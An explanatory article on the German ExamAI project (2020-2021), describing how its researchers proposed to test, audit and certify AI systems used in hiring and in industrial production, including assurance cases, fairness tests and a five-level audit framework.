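# ExamAI: the German Informatics Society's project on testing and auditing AI at work

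## What was ExamAI, who paid for it and who did the work?

ExamAI was a German research project on how to test, audit and certify artificial intelligence in the workplace. It ran from March 2020 to November 2021. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German Informatics Society, led it, and the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs (BMAS) paid for it. Computer scientists, safety engineers, lawyers and policy researchers from five organisations studied AI in personnel management, where software sorts applicants and assigns work, and in industrial production, where robots and driverless vehicles operate in the same space as people.

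Employers had reasons to want AI systems. The project's audit framework, *KI-Audit in der Arbeitswelt* (Waltl and Becker, December 2021), cites decisions that draw on a lot of data, are consistent and cost little. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021), a study of technical standards, describes how AI in factories can take people out of dangerous jobs such as welding and let vehicles find their own way around obstacles. But there were hardly any agreed ways to check such systems. The basic international standard for functional safety (the part of machine safety that depends on control systems working correctly) did not consider the specifics of AI, and personnel software had few standardised requirements of any kind. A European Commission expert group had drawn up seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019, but two years later Waltl and Becker thought it was still unclear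 how anyone would verify them in practice.

### Testing, auditing and certification

Testing means running a system, or part of one, on chosen inputs and comparing the results with a requirement. With ordinary software, a tester writes down an input and the result the specification requires, runs the program, and records a pass or a fail. After a fail, a programmer looks for the fault in the code and repairs it.

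In *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021) examined how each step of this routine changes when a component has learned its behaviour from data. Little of the routine carries over unchanged. Nobody can write a complete specification for a model that recognises traffic signs, their running example, so the requirement becomes a probability, such as that the model must recognise stop signs correctly in, say, 91% of cases. Testers measure that share on a test set, a collection of examples with known answers that the developers did not use to build the model. People usually supply those answers by hand, and they do not always agree on them. A wrong result from the model cannot be traced to a faulty line of code that somebody could correct. If the model misses its target, the developers have to build a new one.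 They also need a fresh test set, because they could use what they know about the old set when building the new model.

The size of the test set limits what a test can establish. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of requiring 99.9% confidence that a model's true accuracy is at least 95%. A model with a true accuracy of only 95% would get through *n* independent cases without a mistake with probability 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 0.1% at *n* = 135, so 135 correct answers in a row would be enough. For a required accuracy of 99.99%, which is closer to what one would want from a machine that can injure somebody, the same calculation gives about 69,000. The result holds only for the conditions that the test set represents, so a set without snow-covered signs, for example, supports no conclusion about winter.

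An audit is broader than a test and more independent of the system's developers. Waltl and Becker start from a software standard of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, which requires a systematic, independent and documented process. The auditors set their criteria beforehand, gather objective evidence and use it to judge whether the system meets the criteria. Waltl and Becker define an AI audit as applying this process to a whole AI system, a part of it such as a data set, or the internal controls around it, using measurable criteria. The auditor of a recruitment system might read the original requirements, ask where the training data came from and find out who oversees the system in daily use, all without running it. If reading documents and code is not enough, the auditor can order tests and use their results as evidence.

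Certification is a formal statement that a system met a particular standard. In many cases a separate body has accredited the certifier, vouching for its technical and organisational ability to apply that standard. Certification therefore requires a standard, which partly explains why a project on testing put so much effort into standards.

### The money and the partners

The Policy Lab Digital, Work & Society (Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft) is a unit in BMAS's department for digitalisation and the labour market. According to the German Informatics Society's *ExamAI* page, the unit follows trends in technology, the economy and society, and works on responses to them with researchers, companies and the social partners (employers' associations and trade unions). The Policy Lab ran a project on AI in work and society, the AI Observatory, and funded ExamAI as part of it. ExamAI's choice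 of fields also fits its funder, since a labour ministry deals with hiring and accidents at work.

The project page and the imprint of the audit framework both name BMAS as the funder, but neither gives the amount. Jöckel and colleagues also credit an internal programme of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large organisation for applied research, so the ministry was not the only funder of research that carries the project's name.

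GI coordinated the consortium and also did research. Nikolas Becker headed the project for the society and co-wrote the standards study and the audit framework, the latter with Bernhard Waltl, a computer scientist who works on AI and law. At the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, Katharina Zweig's group, the Algorithm Accountability Lab, did the work. Zweig, Marc Hauer and a third author described the personnel use cases in 2020, and Hauer later studied how to build fairness into a system from the start. In *Vorstellung des Projekts „KI Testing & Auditing“*, a talk for GI, Hauer and Becker presented first thoughts on acceptance test-driven development (ATDD), in which the parties agree on the tests a system must pass before they start building it.

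Fraunhofer IESE, the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, also in Kaiserslautern, was responsible for human-machine cooperation in industrial production. Its researchers worked on assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property such as safety. Saarland University did the legal work. Georg Borges and two co-authors there wrote a short opinion on AI in personnel management, which was still awaiting publication when the audit framework appeared. In 2020, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin policy think tank, published a paper by Leonie Beining on the difficulties of standardising and certifying trustworthy AI. Beining then joined Becker as a co-author of the standards study.

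In practice, the partners worked together. Hauer wrote the terminology paper with four Fraunhofer researchers because software engineers and data scientists used different words for the same things, or the same words for different things, and had trouble using each other's work.

### Six work packages

The team began by choosing eleven use cases, which made up the first work package and served as concrete examples for all the later ones. Two German reports from 2020 describe them, one for each field. The second package covered the state of standardisation, and the third covered the law that applies to AI at work. When the project started, there was no European AI law, even in draft. The Commission published its proposal for an AI Act on 21 April 2021, thirteen months into the project, and the team examined the proposal's requirements for developers and users in the final stage.

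Packages four and five, on testing, auditing and certification, were the main part of the project. The German Informatics Society lists the publications without assigning them to packages, but by subject most of the research papers belong here:

- *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases for Safety-Critical AI Components* (2021), by Michael Kläs and colleagues, on how to argue that an AI component is safe enough.
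- *Handling Uncertainties of Data-Driven Models in Compliance with Safety Constraints for Autonomous Behaviour* (2021), also by Kläs and colleagues.
- *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021), by Hauer, Adler and Zweig.
- The terminology paper by Jöckel and colleagues.
- The audit framework, which divides an AI system into five levels, and an English conference paper on it by Becker and Waltl, *Auditing and Testing AI* (2022).

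Two 2020 papers from the Kaiserslautern team cover broader subjects. In *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, Krafft, Zweig and König proposed a framework of regulatory requirements for different applications. In *Why Do We Need to Be Bots?*, Krafft, Hauer and Zweig examined what keeps outsiders from finding out whether a recommendation system is biased.

In the sixth package, the team turned the results into policy recommendations, discussed them with outside experts in workshops and published them in two policy briefs. There is also a final report in German. KAN, the German commission that looks after occupational safety in standardisation, recommends the report in its *ExamAI* notice as a competent account of the technical, normative and legal situation. The notice highlights the report's point that the way industry demonstrates safety will probably need a cultural shift.

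### The eleven use cases

Seven of the cases come from personnel management and four from production. The table combines the list in the standards study with the risks that Waltl and Becker describe for the personnel cases.

| Field | System | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Suggestion system on a job platform | It discriminates between job seekers |
| Personnel | Personality assessment from a CV, a form or a video | Nobody can trace which features decided the preselection |
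| Personnel | Background check on applicants | It attributes one person's data to another |
| Personnel | Chatbot of the personnel department | It gives out-of-date or wrong information |
| Personnel | Internal matching of staff to job profiles | It misreads occupational terms that have changed |
| Personnel | Prediction of who is likely to resign | It misjudges employees and handles sensitive data |
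| Personnel | Automatic assignment of work to gig workers | Opaque schedules leave people no say in their work |
| Production | Collaborative robot (cobot) | It installs an air-conditioning compressor incorrectly |
| Production | Cobot | It injures a worker in the eye |
| Production | Route planning for automated vehicles and forklift drivers | It discriminates |
| Production | Automated guided vehicle | It hits a worker |

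The original titles of the personnel cases name products ("HR department chatbot"), while those of the production cases name the mishap. Safety engineers habitually start from the harm and work back to its causes. With a chatbot or a matching system, the harm is much less obvious in advance, and much of the work is finding out what it will be. The route-planning case combines the two fields, since it concerns discrimination on the factory floor.

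In internal job matching, a change in job titles can be enough to cause harm. The system compares what employees or candidates can do with what a vacancy demands, and much of that information comes from occupational titles. Waltl and Becker give the example of nursing in Germany, where the official title in 1985 was *Krankenschwester* for a woman and *Krankenpfleger* for a man. It later became *Gesundheits- und Krankenpfleger/in*, and then *Pflegefachfrau* or *Pflegefachmann*. A nurse who qualified under the first title may fit a vacancy that uses the last one perfectly well, but a system that does not connect the two will pass that nurse over. Waltl and Becker warn of unlawful disadvantage, for instance by sex, but don't explain how it would arise. A system could disadvantage one sex without being given any rule about sex if it had learned to connect only one of the two 1985 titles with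 the modern job. It could also disadvantage older people without any rule about age, because most people with old titles on their certificates are older.

Background checks fail in a simpler way. The software gathers records from many sources and has to match them to the right person. If an applicant has a common name, it may include someone else's records, and the employer then judges the applicant on that person's history. The applicant may never learn why they were rejected. Even if the software is accurate overall, its mistakes are concentrated among people with common names.

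Becker and colleagues say of the production cases in general that once AI takes over a safety-critical function, an error in the AI component can cause an accident. A cobot works beside a person, without the fence that surrounds a conventional industrial robot. If it relies on a learned model to judge where the person's head is, an error can push a gripper or a workpiece into the person's face. Functional safety engineers rate a hazard by the severity of the damage and by its probability, and an eye injury counts as severe even when the arm moves slowly. An acceptable rating then depends mainly on the probability, which is hard to estimate for a learned model.

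The guided vehicle that hits a worker raises the same difficulty, with higher stakes. Such vehicles carry goods through a hall without a driver. A classical safety function is the light barrier, which stops a machine when anything interrupts a beam. It is crude but easy to test. Collision avoidance with AI could let vehicles move more flexibly, because learned models can outperform classical software at recognising objects. But a model that does better on average can still fail to recognise something that was rare in its training data, such as a worker crouching behind a pallet, and if the brakes depend on the model's output, the vehicle will not stop.

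## How did ExamAI propose to test AI for safety and fairness?

Someone still has to decide whether a test result is good enough for a driverless vehicle that might hit a worker, or for software that rejects job applicants. To justify such decisions, ExamAI's researchers used the assurance case, which safety engineers already used to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The researchers also applied it to fairness, where they combined it with acceptance test-driven development (ATDD), which uses tests agreed in advance.

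### Building the argument

In *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Hauer, Adler and Zweig (2021) explain the method with an ADM system (software that makes or prepares decisions, here about people) that preselects job applicants. They start at the top of a tree with the main claim, that the system is "fair enough". In the example, this means the employer has reduced the risk of discrimination lawsuits to an acceptable level. They do not aim for a system free of discrimination, which they consider impossible in principle.

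That goal is questionable because an employer could keep the risk of lawsuits low while treating many people unfairly. An applicant who never learns why the software rejected them is unlikely to sue. A team can choose a stricter goal, but the method doesn't require one.

The team writes the system's intended operating context and its own assumptions next to the claim. It then adds an argument that explains how the claim divides into sub-claims and why these would together establish it. The team repeats this for each sub-claim until it reaches statements that a test result or a document can directly support as evidence.

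For the job application system, some sub-claims concern test results. Others concern how the team chose the tests, for example that it followed the agreed procedure for selecting fairness measures. Two further sub-claims can become false over time: that nobody has published a new fairness measure the team should consider, and that the known conflicts between measures are still the same. An assurance case may therefore no longer support its conclusion even if the software hasn't changed.

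An auditor who doubts the conclusion can go through the tree and look for the weak step, such as an assumption that no longer holds or a set of sub-claims that leaves something out. A test report alone contains the figures but not the reasons for thinking them sufficient.

### Agreeing on the tests

The law forbids discrimination but does not say how to measure it, and computer scientists have proposed about twenty formulas. Acceptance test-driven development (ATDD) is a way to choose among them. Normally, a customer representative, a developer and a tester write example situations that show how the software should behave. Hauer and colleagues add lawyers, data scientists, ethicists and members of the groups that the system might disadvantage.

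The participants collect situations that somebody might perceive as unfair. For example, a woman might be rejected while a man with the same grades and experience gets an interview. For each kind of situation, they look for a fairness measure that would detect it and set a threshold beyond which they consider the decisions a problem. If no measure fits, they record the gap. They then turn the thresholds into tests, automated where possible, which developers can rerun after every retraining or code change. The test results become evidence at the bottom of the assurance case, and the reasons for choosing each measure and threshold go further up, in the argument.

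One threshold per measure may be too few, so Hauer and colleagues suggest two, one for a test set that reflects the actual mix of applicants and one for a test set with equal numbers from each group. Suppose that 95% of applicants belong to a majority for whom the system errs in 2% of cases, and 5% to a minority for whom it errs in 20%. The error rate on the first set is 2.9%, which hides the minority's much higher rate. On the second set it is 11%, which makes the problem easier to see but doesn't reflect the error rate among the employer's actual applicants.

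Testers can also swap the gender in real applications and check whether the decisions change. This catches a system that uses the gender field directly, but it would miss one that infers gender from other details, such as the feminine job title *Krankenschwester* on an old nursing certificate, unless the testers changed those too.

### One set of decisions, two verdicts

The figures below are invented for illustration. An employer uses a system to decide which of 100 men and 100 women to invite to an interview.

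| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited, of all applicants | 30 of 100 (30%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Invited, of the qualified | 24 of 40 (60%) | 17 of 28 (61%) | 1.01 |
| Invited, of the unqualified | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 72 (6%) | 0.56 |

One fairness measure compares the invitation rates of men and women among all applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.70, so the system fails if the team has set the threshold at 0.8, which US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Another measure compares only qualified men and women. Both groups have about a 60% chance of being invited, so the system passes.

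Both calculations are correct. They give different results because 40 of the men but only 28 of the women count as qualified, and the right measure depends on the reason for that difference. If the job legally requires a licence that fewer of the women hold, it makes sense to compare only qualified applicants. But if "qualified" means that an applicant resembles people whom recruiters rated highly in the past, and those recruiters underrated women, the second measure reproduces and hides their prejudice, while the first still shows the gap. A team that relies on the second measure needs a further sub-claim, that the label "qualified" is sound, and evidence for it. The team could ask independent assessors to grade a sample of applications without names.

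The numbers are also so small that a gap of nine or more invitations would turn up by chance about one time in six, even if the system's underlying invitation rate were the same for both sexes. An acceptance criterion therefore needs a sample size or a confidence level as well as a threshold.

Hauer and colleagues warn that fairness measures often conflict, and that a team must choose criteria the system can satisfy together. In the illustration, whether that is possible depends on the threshold. If the system treated women exactly like men with the same qualification, it would invite 60% of the 28 qualified women and 10% of the 72 others, or 24 women in total. The ratio is then 24 to 30, or exactly 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the employer would have to invite 27 women, which would require treating some of them differently from equally qualified men.

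### Two criteria for safety

In the production cases, people disagree less about what to prevent, but it is hard to make failures rare enough. Traditional safety standards prescribe software measures according to the level of risk, and Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, doubt that anyone can extend this scheme to learned models. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Models for common classification tasks are wrong between once in ten and once in a thousand cases, even after developers take many of the usual precautions.

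Adler and Klaes propose that the manufacturer first show that conventional software could hardly do the job, and that the rest of the machine limits the damage when the model is wrong. The argument then covers the model itself, in two branches with different criteria for an acceptable risk.

The first criterion is that the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Developers must keep improving the model as long as an improvement is worth its cost, so the standard becomes stricter as the technology improves. The second criterion is a fixed upper limit on the probability of a dangerous failure, and testers must confirm with a stated level of confidence that the model does not exceed it. This limit is needed because even the best available model may be too dangerous. For example, a state-of-the-art model that misreads one stop sign in 200 is not fit to drive a car on its own, however much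 effort went into it.

The Fraunhofer team illustrated the two criteria with a driverless transport vehicle. A forklift driver who meets somebody on foot watches where the person is heading, makes eye contact and looks for a gesture that means "go ahead". To be similarly flexible, a driverless vehicle would need a learned component that recognises whether a person has noticed it and is giving way. The critical failure is detecting such a gesture when the person made none, and the limit is one such failure in *N* cases. The team would derive *N* from a comparison with human drivers. This can be less demanding than the principle behind most functional safety standards, which allows a product to add hardly anything to the existing death rate.

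The team left *N* open but suggested a confidence level at which the probability of wrongly confirming the limit is below 0.0001. If *N* were 1,000, the calculation from the traffic sign example would require about 9,200 independent test cases with no critical failures, all from conditions that the vehicle will really meet.

Each branch draws on different stages of the work. While developers train and tune a model, they gather reasons to believe that the risk is as low as practicable. They cannot yet show that it is below the limit, because they are still fitting the model to the data. The final test on fresh data can show this but does not improve the model. With separate branches, a manufacturer cannot use its effort to excuse exceeding the limit, or use a risk well below the limit to justify skipping a practicable improvement.

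The Fraunhofer team recognized that critics could challenge either branch of the argument. Too little is known about which quality measures reduce risk, and by how much, to be sure that the risk is as low as practicable. There is also little practical experience to justify a particular limit. The team proposed collecting data once the machine is in use and correcting the argument accordingly, so the first machines go into service on the weakest evidence. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues later worked on combining test results with data from operation in one argument, in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022).

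### A shared vocabulary

An assurance case of this kind needs contributions from both data scientists and engineers, who may mean different things by "tested". During development, data scientists repeatedly measure a model's performance on what they call validation data to find its weak points. Jöckel and colleagues call this "analysis" and use "testing" only for measuring performance on fresh data to show whether the model meets its requirements. If an engineer mistakes an analysis result for a test result, it ends up as evidence in the wrong branch of the safety argument.

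Much of their paper matches concepts from software testing with their equivalents in machine learning. A test case corresponds to a single data point with its correct answer. The object under test is the trained model, because a training algorithm without programming errors can still produce a bad model. One script that runs the model on the whole data set replaces the test scripts that software engineers write for individual cases.

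Test coverage was harder to match with a data science equivalent. Software engineers measure the share of the requirements, or of the code, that their tests have exercised, which helps them decide when to stop testing. Data scientists mostly stop when they reach the end of the test set, whatever it contains. Some researchers have proposed neuron coverage, which requires the test inputs to activate the units of a neural network beyond a set level, but no such coverage figure accounts for situations that nobody foresaw. Jöckel and colleagues describe an alternative in which experts list influences such as rain or a dirty lens and check that the data include the relevant combinations. They note that people often don't do this explicitly in practice. They offered their mapping between the two fields as a basis for discussion and did not test it with a development team.

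### Handling uncertainty while the system runs

A test result averages over many situations, some much harder for the model than others. Kläs and Sembach had already proposed a way to tell easier situations from harder ones in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). Their wrapper is software that surrounds an existing model and attaches an uncertainty estimate to each output. The estimate reflects how well the model fits, how good the input data are and whether the situation lies within the intended conditions of use.

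The machine then has to use the estimate. ExamAI published a paper on this in 2021. Several of its researchers and a colleague from Bosch then compared four designs in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022). Their example is a vehicle following another. The gap it needs depends on how hard the leading vehicle can brake, and therefore on the grip of the road. If grip is the only limit, a vehicle with speed *v* stops within *v*²/(2*gμ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the friction coefficient. At 72 km/h, this is about 20 metres for a coefficient of 1.0 and 41 metres for 0.5.

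A conventional controller always assumes that the leader has the highest possible grip, because the worst case for the follower is a leader that stops abruptly. If the controller could rely on a measured grip of 0.5 instead of assuming 1.0, the follower could drive about 20 metres closer. An estimate that is too low is dangerous because the follower would then drive too close.

In the simplest design, the uncertainty supervisor, the software compares the uncertainty of the estimate with a fixed limit. If the uncertainty exceeds the limit, the software discards the estimate and uses the worst-case value. The safety margin selector considers a range of possible values, each with its own uncertainty, and picks one that is cautious enough. Suppose the model's estimate is 0.5, but only 0.7 satisfies the limit. The supervisor falls back to 1.0, which doesn't shorten the gap, whereas the selector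 uses 0.7 and shortens it by almost nine metres. The other two designs are versions of these in which the limit varies with the situation, so the software tolerates more uncertainty at low speed, when a collision would do less harm.

Groß and colleagues simulated the designs and concluded that a variable limit improves performance. They also quote a warning from the automotive safety standard against dividing driving into ever narrower situations until each appears to need little protection. On a factory floor, using the worst-case value would mean assuming that a person is not giving way, and stopping. All four designs depend on the uncertainty estimates, so the assurance case needs separate evidence for those estimates.

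### Objections from practice

Adler and Klaes presented the proposal at a workshop with people from industry, the statutory accident insurers, and occupational safety and standardisation bodies. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank and project partner now called interface, published the resulting policy paper, *KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen* (2021). The paper's chapter on assurance cases as a solution has a question mark in its title.

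The workshop's most serious doubt was whether different auditors would reach the same result on the same assurance case, since there are no objective criteria for accepting one. Researchers have devised ways to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, but a review cited by Adler and Klaes found "no plausible justification" for relying on any of them when deciding whether to deploy a critical system. The problem is at least as bad for fairness. Hauer and colleagues concede that their process does not lead to a unique result, so two competent teams could set different thresholds for the same recruitment system and each produce a well-documented case.

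The other objections were more practical. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well. Suppliers, manufacturers and operators would have to show each other how their products work, which may expose trade secrets. And a checklist, which demands less thought, can be faster and cheaper.

Adler and Klaes argue, however, that an assurance case lets a manufacturer focus on whatever makes the particular machine safer. It also reveals assumptions that a checklist may leave unstated. For instance, if a machine detects workers with an infrared camera, its safety depends on their body heat being detectable through their clothes, so the operator may have to restrict what they wear.

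### Later trials

Hauer took the method into an Austrian research project called fAIr by design. Its most detailed trial was of software, made by a company called rotable, that plans which hospital and department doctors in training go to next. *Using Assurance Cases to assure the fulfillment of non-functional requirements* (Hauer, Müller-Kress and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, as does Hauer's doctoral thesis, *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2024).

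The project team began by interviewing students, doctors and hospital administrators. Avoiding discrimination in the usual sense was only one of seven things they meant by fairness. Students also wanted to stay at one hospital for a minimum period, to learn about their next placement early, and to finish their training in about the same time as everyone else. Six people, two from each of three companies, then built the assurance case with Hauer as facilitator. Hauer recommends leaving the first draft to one person or a small group and limiting later sessions to two to four people. Hauer also recommends choosing a facilitator from outside the development team, who will not be tempted to steer the discussion away from known problems.

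They had about 20 steps of argument, 70 sub-claims and 80 required pieces of evidence, about 30 of them unique. Half of the evidence was not available yet because the software lacked the functions to produce it, such as a way for students to comment on their plans. About a quarter, including statistics for the students, was not part of the original plan for the system.

This is decent evidence that the method helps a team find requirements, but it is not evidence that the planner was fair, because so much of the support was missing when the results came out. The evidence also comes from people who developed the process, and there was no comparison team that had collected requirements in the ordinary way. Hauer says that the usefulness of assurance cases for audits and certification needs further research. Outsiders cannot check the argument because the published diagram of the case shows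 the tree's structure but omits its contents for confidentiality.

In *Integrating Fairness in AI Development*, Reisinger and Wazir (2024) report on work with three development teams in the same Austrian project. They found it valuable to include "challengers", people with or without technical training who point out what is unclear and could lead to unfairness. Some companies had difficulty learning enough about data quality and systematic evaluation to run the tests. The partners were small companies, start-ups and cultural or non-governmental organisations, so their experience may not apply to large employers. Reisinger and Wazir report no measurements of whether the systems became fairer.

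Other researchers have worked on tools. In 2023 Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, including staff of the machine tool maker TRUMPF, tried out a way for data scientists to build assurance cases, using the quality of test data as their example. *Fair by design* (2024), which is unrelated to the Austrian project, describes an open-source tool for assurance cases about fairness and other ethical goals. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (2025) presents another open-source tool, which helps organisations gather evidence of fairness from early design through to monitoring in use. Its developers demonstrated it with walkthroughs of case studies in finance and healthcare. Walkthroughs can show that the tool's steps fit together, but testing whether those steps make decisions fairer would require comparing systems built with and without them.

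## How does ExamAI's audit framework work?

An assurance case explains why a system should be considered safe or fair, but an auditor may have no such case to examine, only the software, some documents and a complaint about a decision. Waltl and Becker designed their framework to help that auditor work out where to look. They treat an AI system as both social and technical, because its behaviour depends on the people who ordered, built and run it as well as on code and data. They divide the system into five levels with three parts each, and list five sample questions for each part, 75 in all.

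| Level | Parts | One of the audit questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use case | Stakeholders, requirements, documentation | Do any of the requirements raise legal problems? |
| 2. Life cycle | Governance, development, operation | How do the operators notice failures and misbehaviour? |
| 3. ADM system | Algorithms, data, infrastructure | How did the team check that the data are sound and representative? |
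| 4. Decision structure | Error rate and performance, interpretability, robustness | How accurate is the trained model? |
| 5. Single decision | Input, output, metadata | Does the system store the input, so that somebody can trace the decision? |

Users deal with only two of these levels, when they enter data into the ADM system and when they receive a decision. A change at one level can also affect another. If developers replace the learning algorithm (level 3), for instance, the new one may no longer supply a confidence value with each answer (level 5). An auditor may concentrate on some levels, but Waltl and Becker consider an audit incomplete if it neglects any of them.

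### The use case and the life cycle

Most of the examples concern a hypothetical company with a chatbot that answers employees' questions about personnel matters. The managing director never uses the chatbot but is still a stakeholder, because he or she hopes it will make the staff more satisfied. A new employee finds that the chatbot cannot answer in English. Colleagues check the written requirements and find that nobody had asked for a second language. The software does what the company ordered, so the company has to add a requirement before anyone changes the code.

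Documentation matters most when parts of a system come from different suppliers. For example, the component that words the chatbot's answers turns out to be unable to produce gender-neutral German. Because the documentation records the component's supplier, version and data formats, the company can replace it and keep the rest of the system.

At level 2, the auditor looks at how the system changes over time. Developers of large platforms may release several updates a day, so an inspection of the software can soon be out of date. In the example, the company buys the chatbot as a cloud service because building its own would cost too much. Its usual quality control is no longer enough, so it sets precise rules for the supplier's processes and documentation. The development team keeps a list of short descriptions of what users need. An auditor can use this list to see what the team built and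 what it never considered.

Once the chatbot is running, employees begin to ask about short-time work, a German scheme in which employers cut hours and the state replaces part of the lost pay. The developers had not prepared the model for this subject, and its confidence values drop. A monitoring system alerts the operations staff, who arrange for more training data. *Auditing of AI* (2024), a review of the field, describes a more extensive proposal by Minkkinen and colleagues, in which software continuously checks an AI system against norms and standards in nearly real time.

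### Tracing an error to its source

Wrong answers that look alike to the user can have different causes. In one example, the chatbot correctly interprets an employee's question but refers the employee to the wrong document. The IT department examines the chatbot's two algorithms, a neural network that extracts the meaning of the question and a decision tree that matches it to an answer. The network works correctly, but the tree is incomplete. Since people can read a decision tree, the staff soon find the gap and add the missing rules.

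In the other example, employees ask how to record their working hours and get information about something else. This time the error comes from the network, which does not recognise the vocabulary because none of the sample questions in its training data dealt with the subject. The developers have to add suitable examples and train the network again, since there is no rule to correct.

Level 4 concerns the trained model, which Waltl and Becker call the decision structure. They separate it from the algorithm and the data because neither is enough on its own to predict how the finished model will behave. In their main example, a company uses software to screen CVs. The company expands and starts to receive CVs in a new language, so employees rate many of these by hand and compare their ratings with the software's. They calculate precision, the share of the software's selections that the employees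 also rated suitable, and recall, the share of suitable applicants that the software selected.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the employees consider 50 of 200 applicants suitable and the system selects 40, including 10 of those 50. Precision is then 25% and recall 20%, the same as expected from picking 40 CVs at random. In the original example, the system also proves useless for the new language, and the company stops using it for those CVs.

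The same software rejects an applicant with an unusual career whom the managers would have liked to meet. Because the model is a neural network, nobody can read the reason from it directly. The staff use LIME, a statistical method that approximates a complex model with a simpler one around a single case. They find that the applicant's doctorate, in an unusual subject at a small foreign university, weighed heavily against the application. The managers are unhappy about this but keep the system on the condition that it displays the three most influential features with every decision.

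The display is a weak remedy because it tells recruiters what influenced a rejection, but the model will keep marking down such doctorates unless somebody overrides it. Waltl and Becker do not discuss whether the model's treatment of foreign universities could also disadvantage people by ethnic origin, which an auditor would need to check.

ExamAI's example for robustness is an imagined add-on that judges from applicants' photographs and social media pictures whether their leisure activities suit the company. Testers easily fool the software with fictitious applicants whose pictures have been manipulated, and management stops the project. An auditor who had started at level 1 could have objected earlier by asking whether the company was allowed to judge applicants this way at all.

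At level 5, the auditor examines individual decisions. When the chatbot gives a wrong answer, the IT staff repeat the question with slightly different wording and find that it does not recognize some of the company's abbreviations. They add these and decide to build a permanent test set of common questions with the expected answers. They also use the confidence value, a type of metadata, to make the chatbot say that it has no suitable answer when confidence is very low.

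Stored inputs help an auditor reconstruct a decision, but they may contain more personal data than the system needs. The example company finds names and email addresses in the stored questions and agrees with the works council, the employees' elected representatives, to stop collecting them. Waltl and Becker leave the question of whether the law requires a company to store inputs for a separate legal assessment.

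### Who carries out the audit?

The framework allows for three kinds of audit. Waltl and Becker give no prices, so the table compares the main burdens.

| | Who checks | Cost | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| External audit | An organisation separate from the company and free of its influence | Outsiders need time, data and documents, and may see trade secrets | Highest, if the auditor is competent and independent |
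| Internal audit | A unit of the same company, such as its internal audit department | The company needs its own auditors with skills in statistics and data analysis | Useful within the company, limited outside it |
| Self-assessment | The unit responsible for developing the system | Little organisational effort and no disclosure, but extra work for the project team | Lowest, because the team judges its own work |

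Besides costing little, self-assessment lets developers think about the criteria while they build, because they know them from the start. They can also adapt criteria that don't fit the project, although this would allow them to relax one that they expect to fail. If a central department runs the checks but the developers keep the final responsibility, it is still a self-assessment rather than an independent audit.

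External auditors can have quite different relationships with the company whose system they audit. Hauer uses the international guidelines for auditing management systems, which distinguish audits by customers and other interested parties from audits by independent organisations. For example, an employer that checks recruitment software before buying it is outside the company that made it, but has its own interest in the result.

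Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, are stricter. They allow the audited company to pay the auditor only if there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. Without such safeguards, they count even an outside contractor's check as self-assessment. They also want at least part of the result made public. Several of them work for BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, so they have a commercial interest in demand for them. But others share their doubts about internal checks. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, call internal auditing insufficient, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents independent use of an assessment framework as a way to reduce conflicts of interest and make the results more credible.

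A company can combine the approaches by having its own staff test the system and document the results, and an external auditor then examine the quality of that work. Lam and colleagues prefer this because it saves effort and because auditors who run the tests themselves may not judge their own testing objectively. They concede that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping.

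An outsider may learn very little without the operator's cooperation. In 2020, a German television station told Hauer and two colleagues that its Facebook subscribers had complained of seeing mainly its posts about accidents and crime. The researchers set up 30 artificial accounts that followed the station and recorded which posts appeared. Within ten days, Facebook had banned all but one. In the remaining data, no two accounts received the same selection of posts on the same day, but there was too little data to show whether the subscribers were right. Answering many of the questions in ExamAI's framework, such as those about requirements and training data, depends even more on the operator's willingness to provide information.

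### The EU's self-assessment list

As a case study, Waltl and Becker examined the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI). The European Commission's expert group published it in July 2020, after a study with more than 350 participants. The list turns the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI into questions for developers and users of AI systems, for example whether a system could make the workforce lose skills. The possible answers are "yes", "to some extent", "no" and "don't know". A free online version then draws a chart of the system's strengths and weaknesses.

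They think the list achieves its aim of working for any AI system. But because it is so general, it overlooks the characteristics of particular fields, and they would want a version adapted to personnel management. The questions also rarely deal with the technical side of a system, and it is unclear who should answer them and at what stage of development. They suggest combining the seven requirements with their own five levels.

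ExamAI's own 75 questions are more technical and easier to assign to the right person, though they are hardly more specific to personnel management. One mentions equal treatment law among other legal standards, but none is about applicants, job titles or interviews.

The questions also don't specify what counts as a passing answer, although Waltl and Becker define an AI audit as a check against measurable criteria. A company can describe in detail how it checked its data, and the auditor may still not know whether that was enough. Waltl and Becker present the questions as an incomplete starting point, so each auditor would have to add criteria. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* offers one way to do this, with a table that defines what a system must achieve to reach each maturity level for each property.

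### From a law to a test

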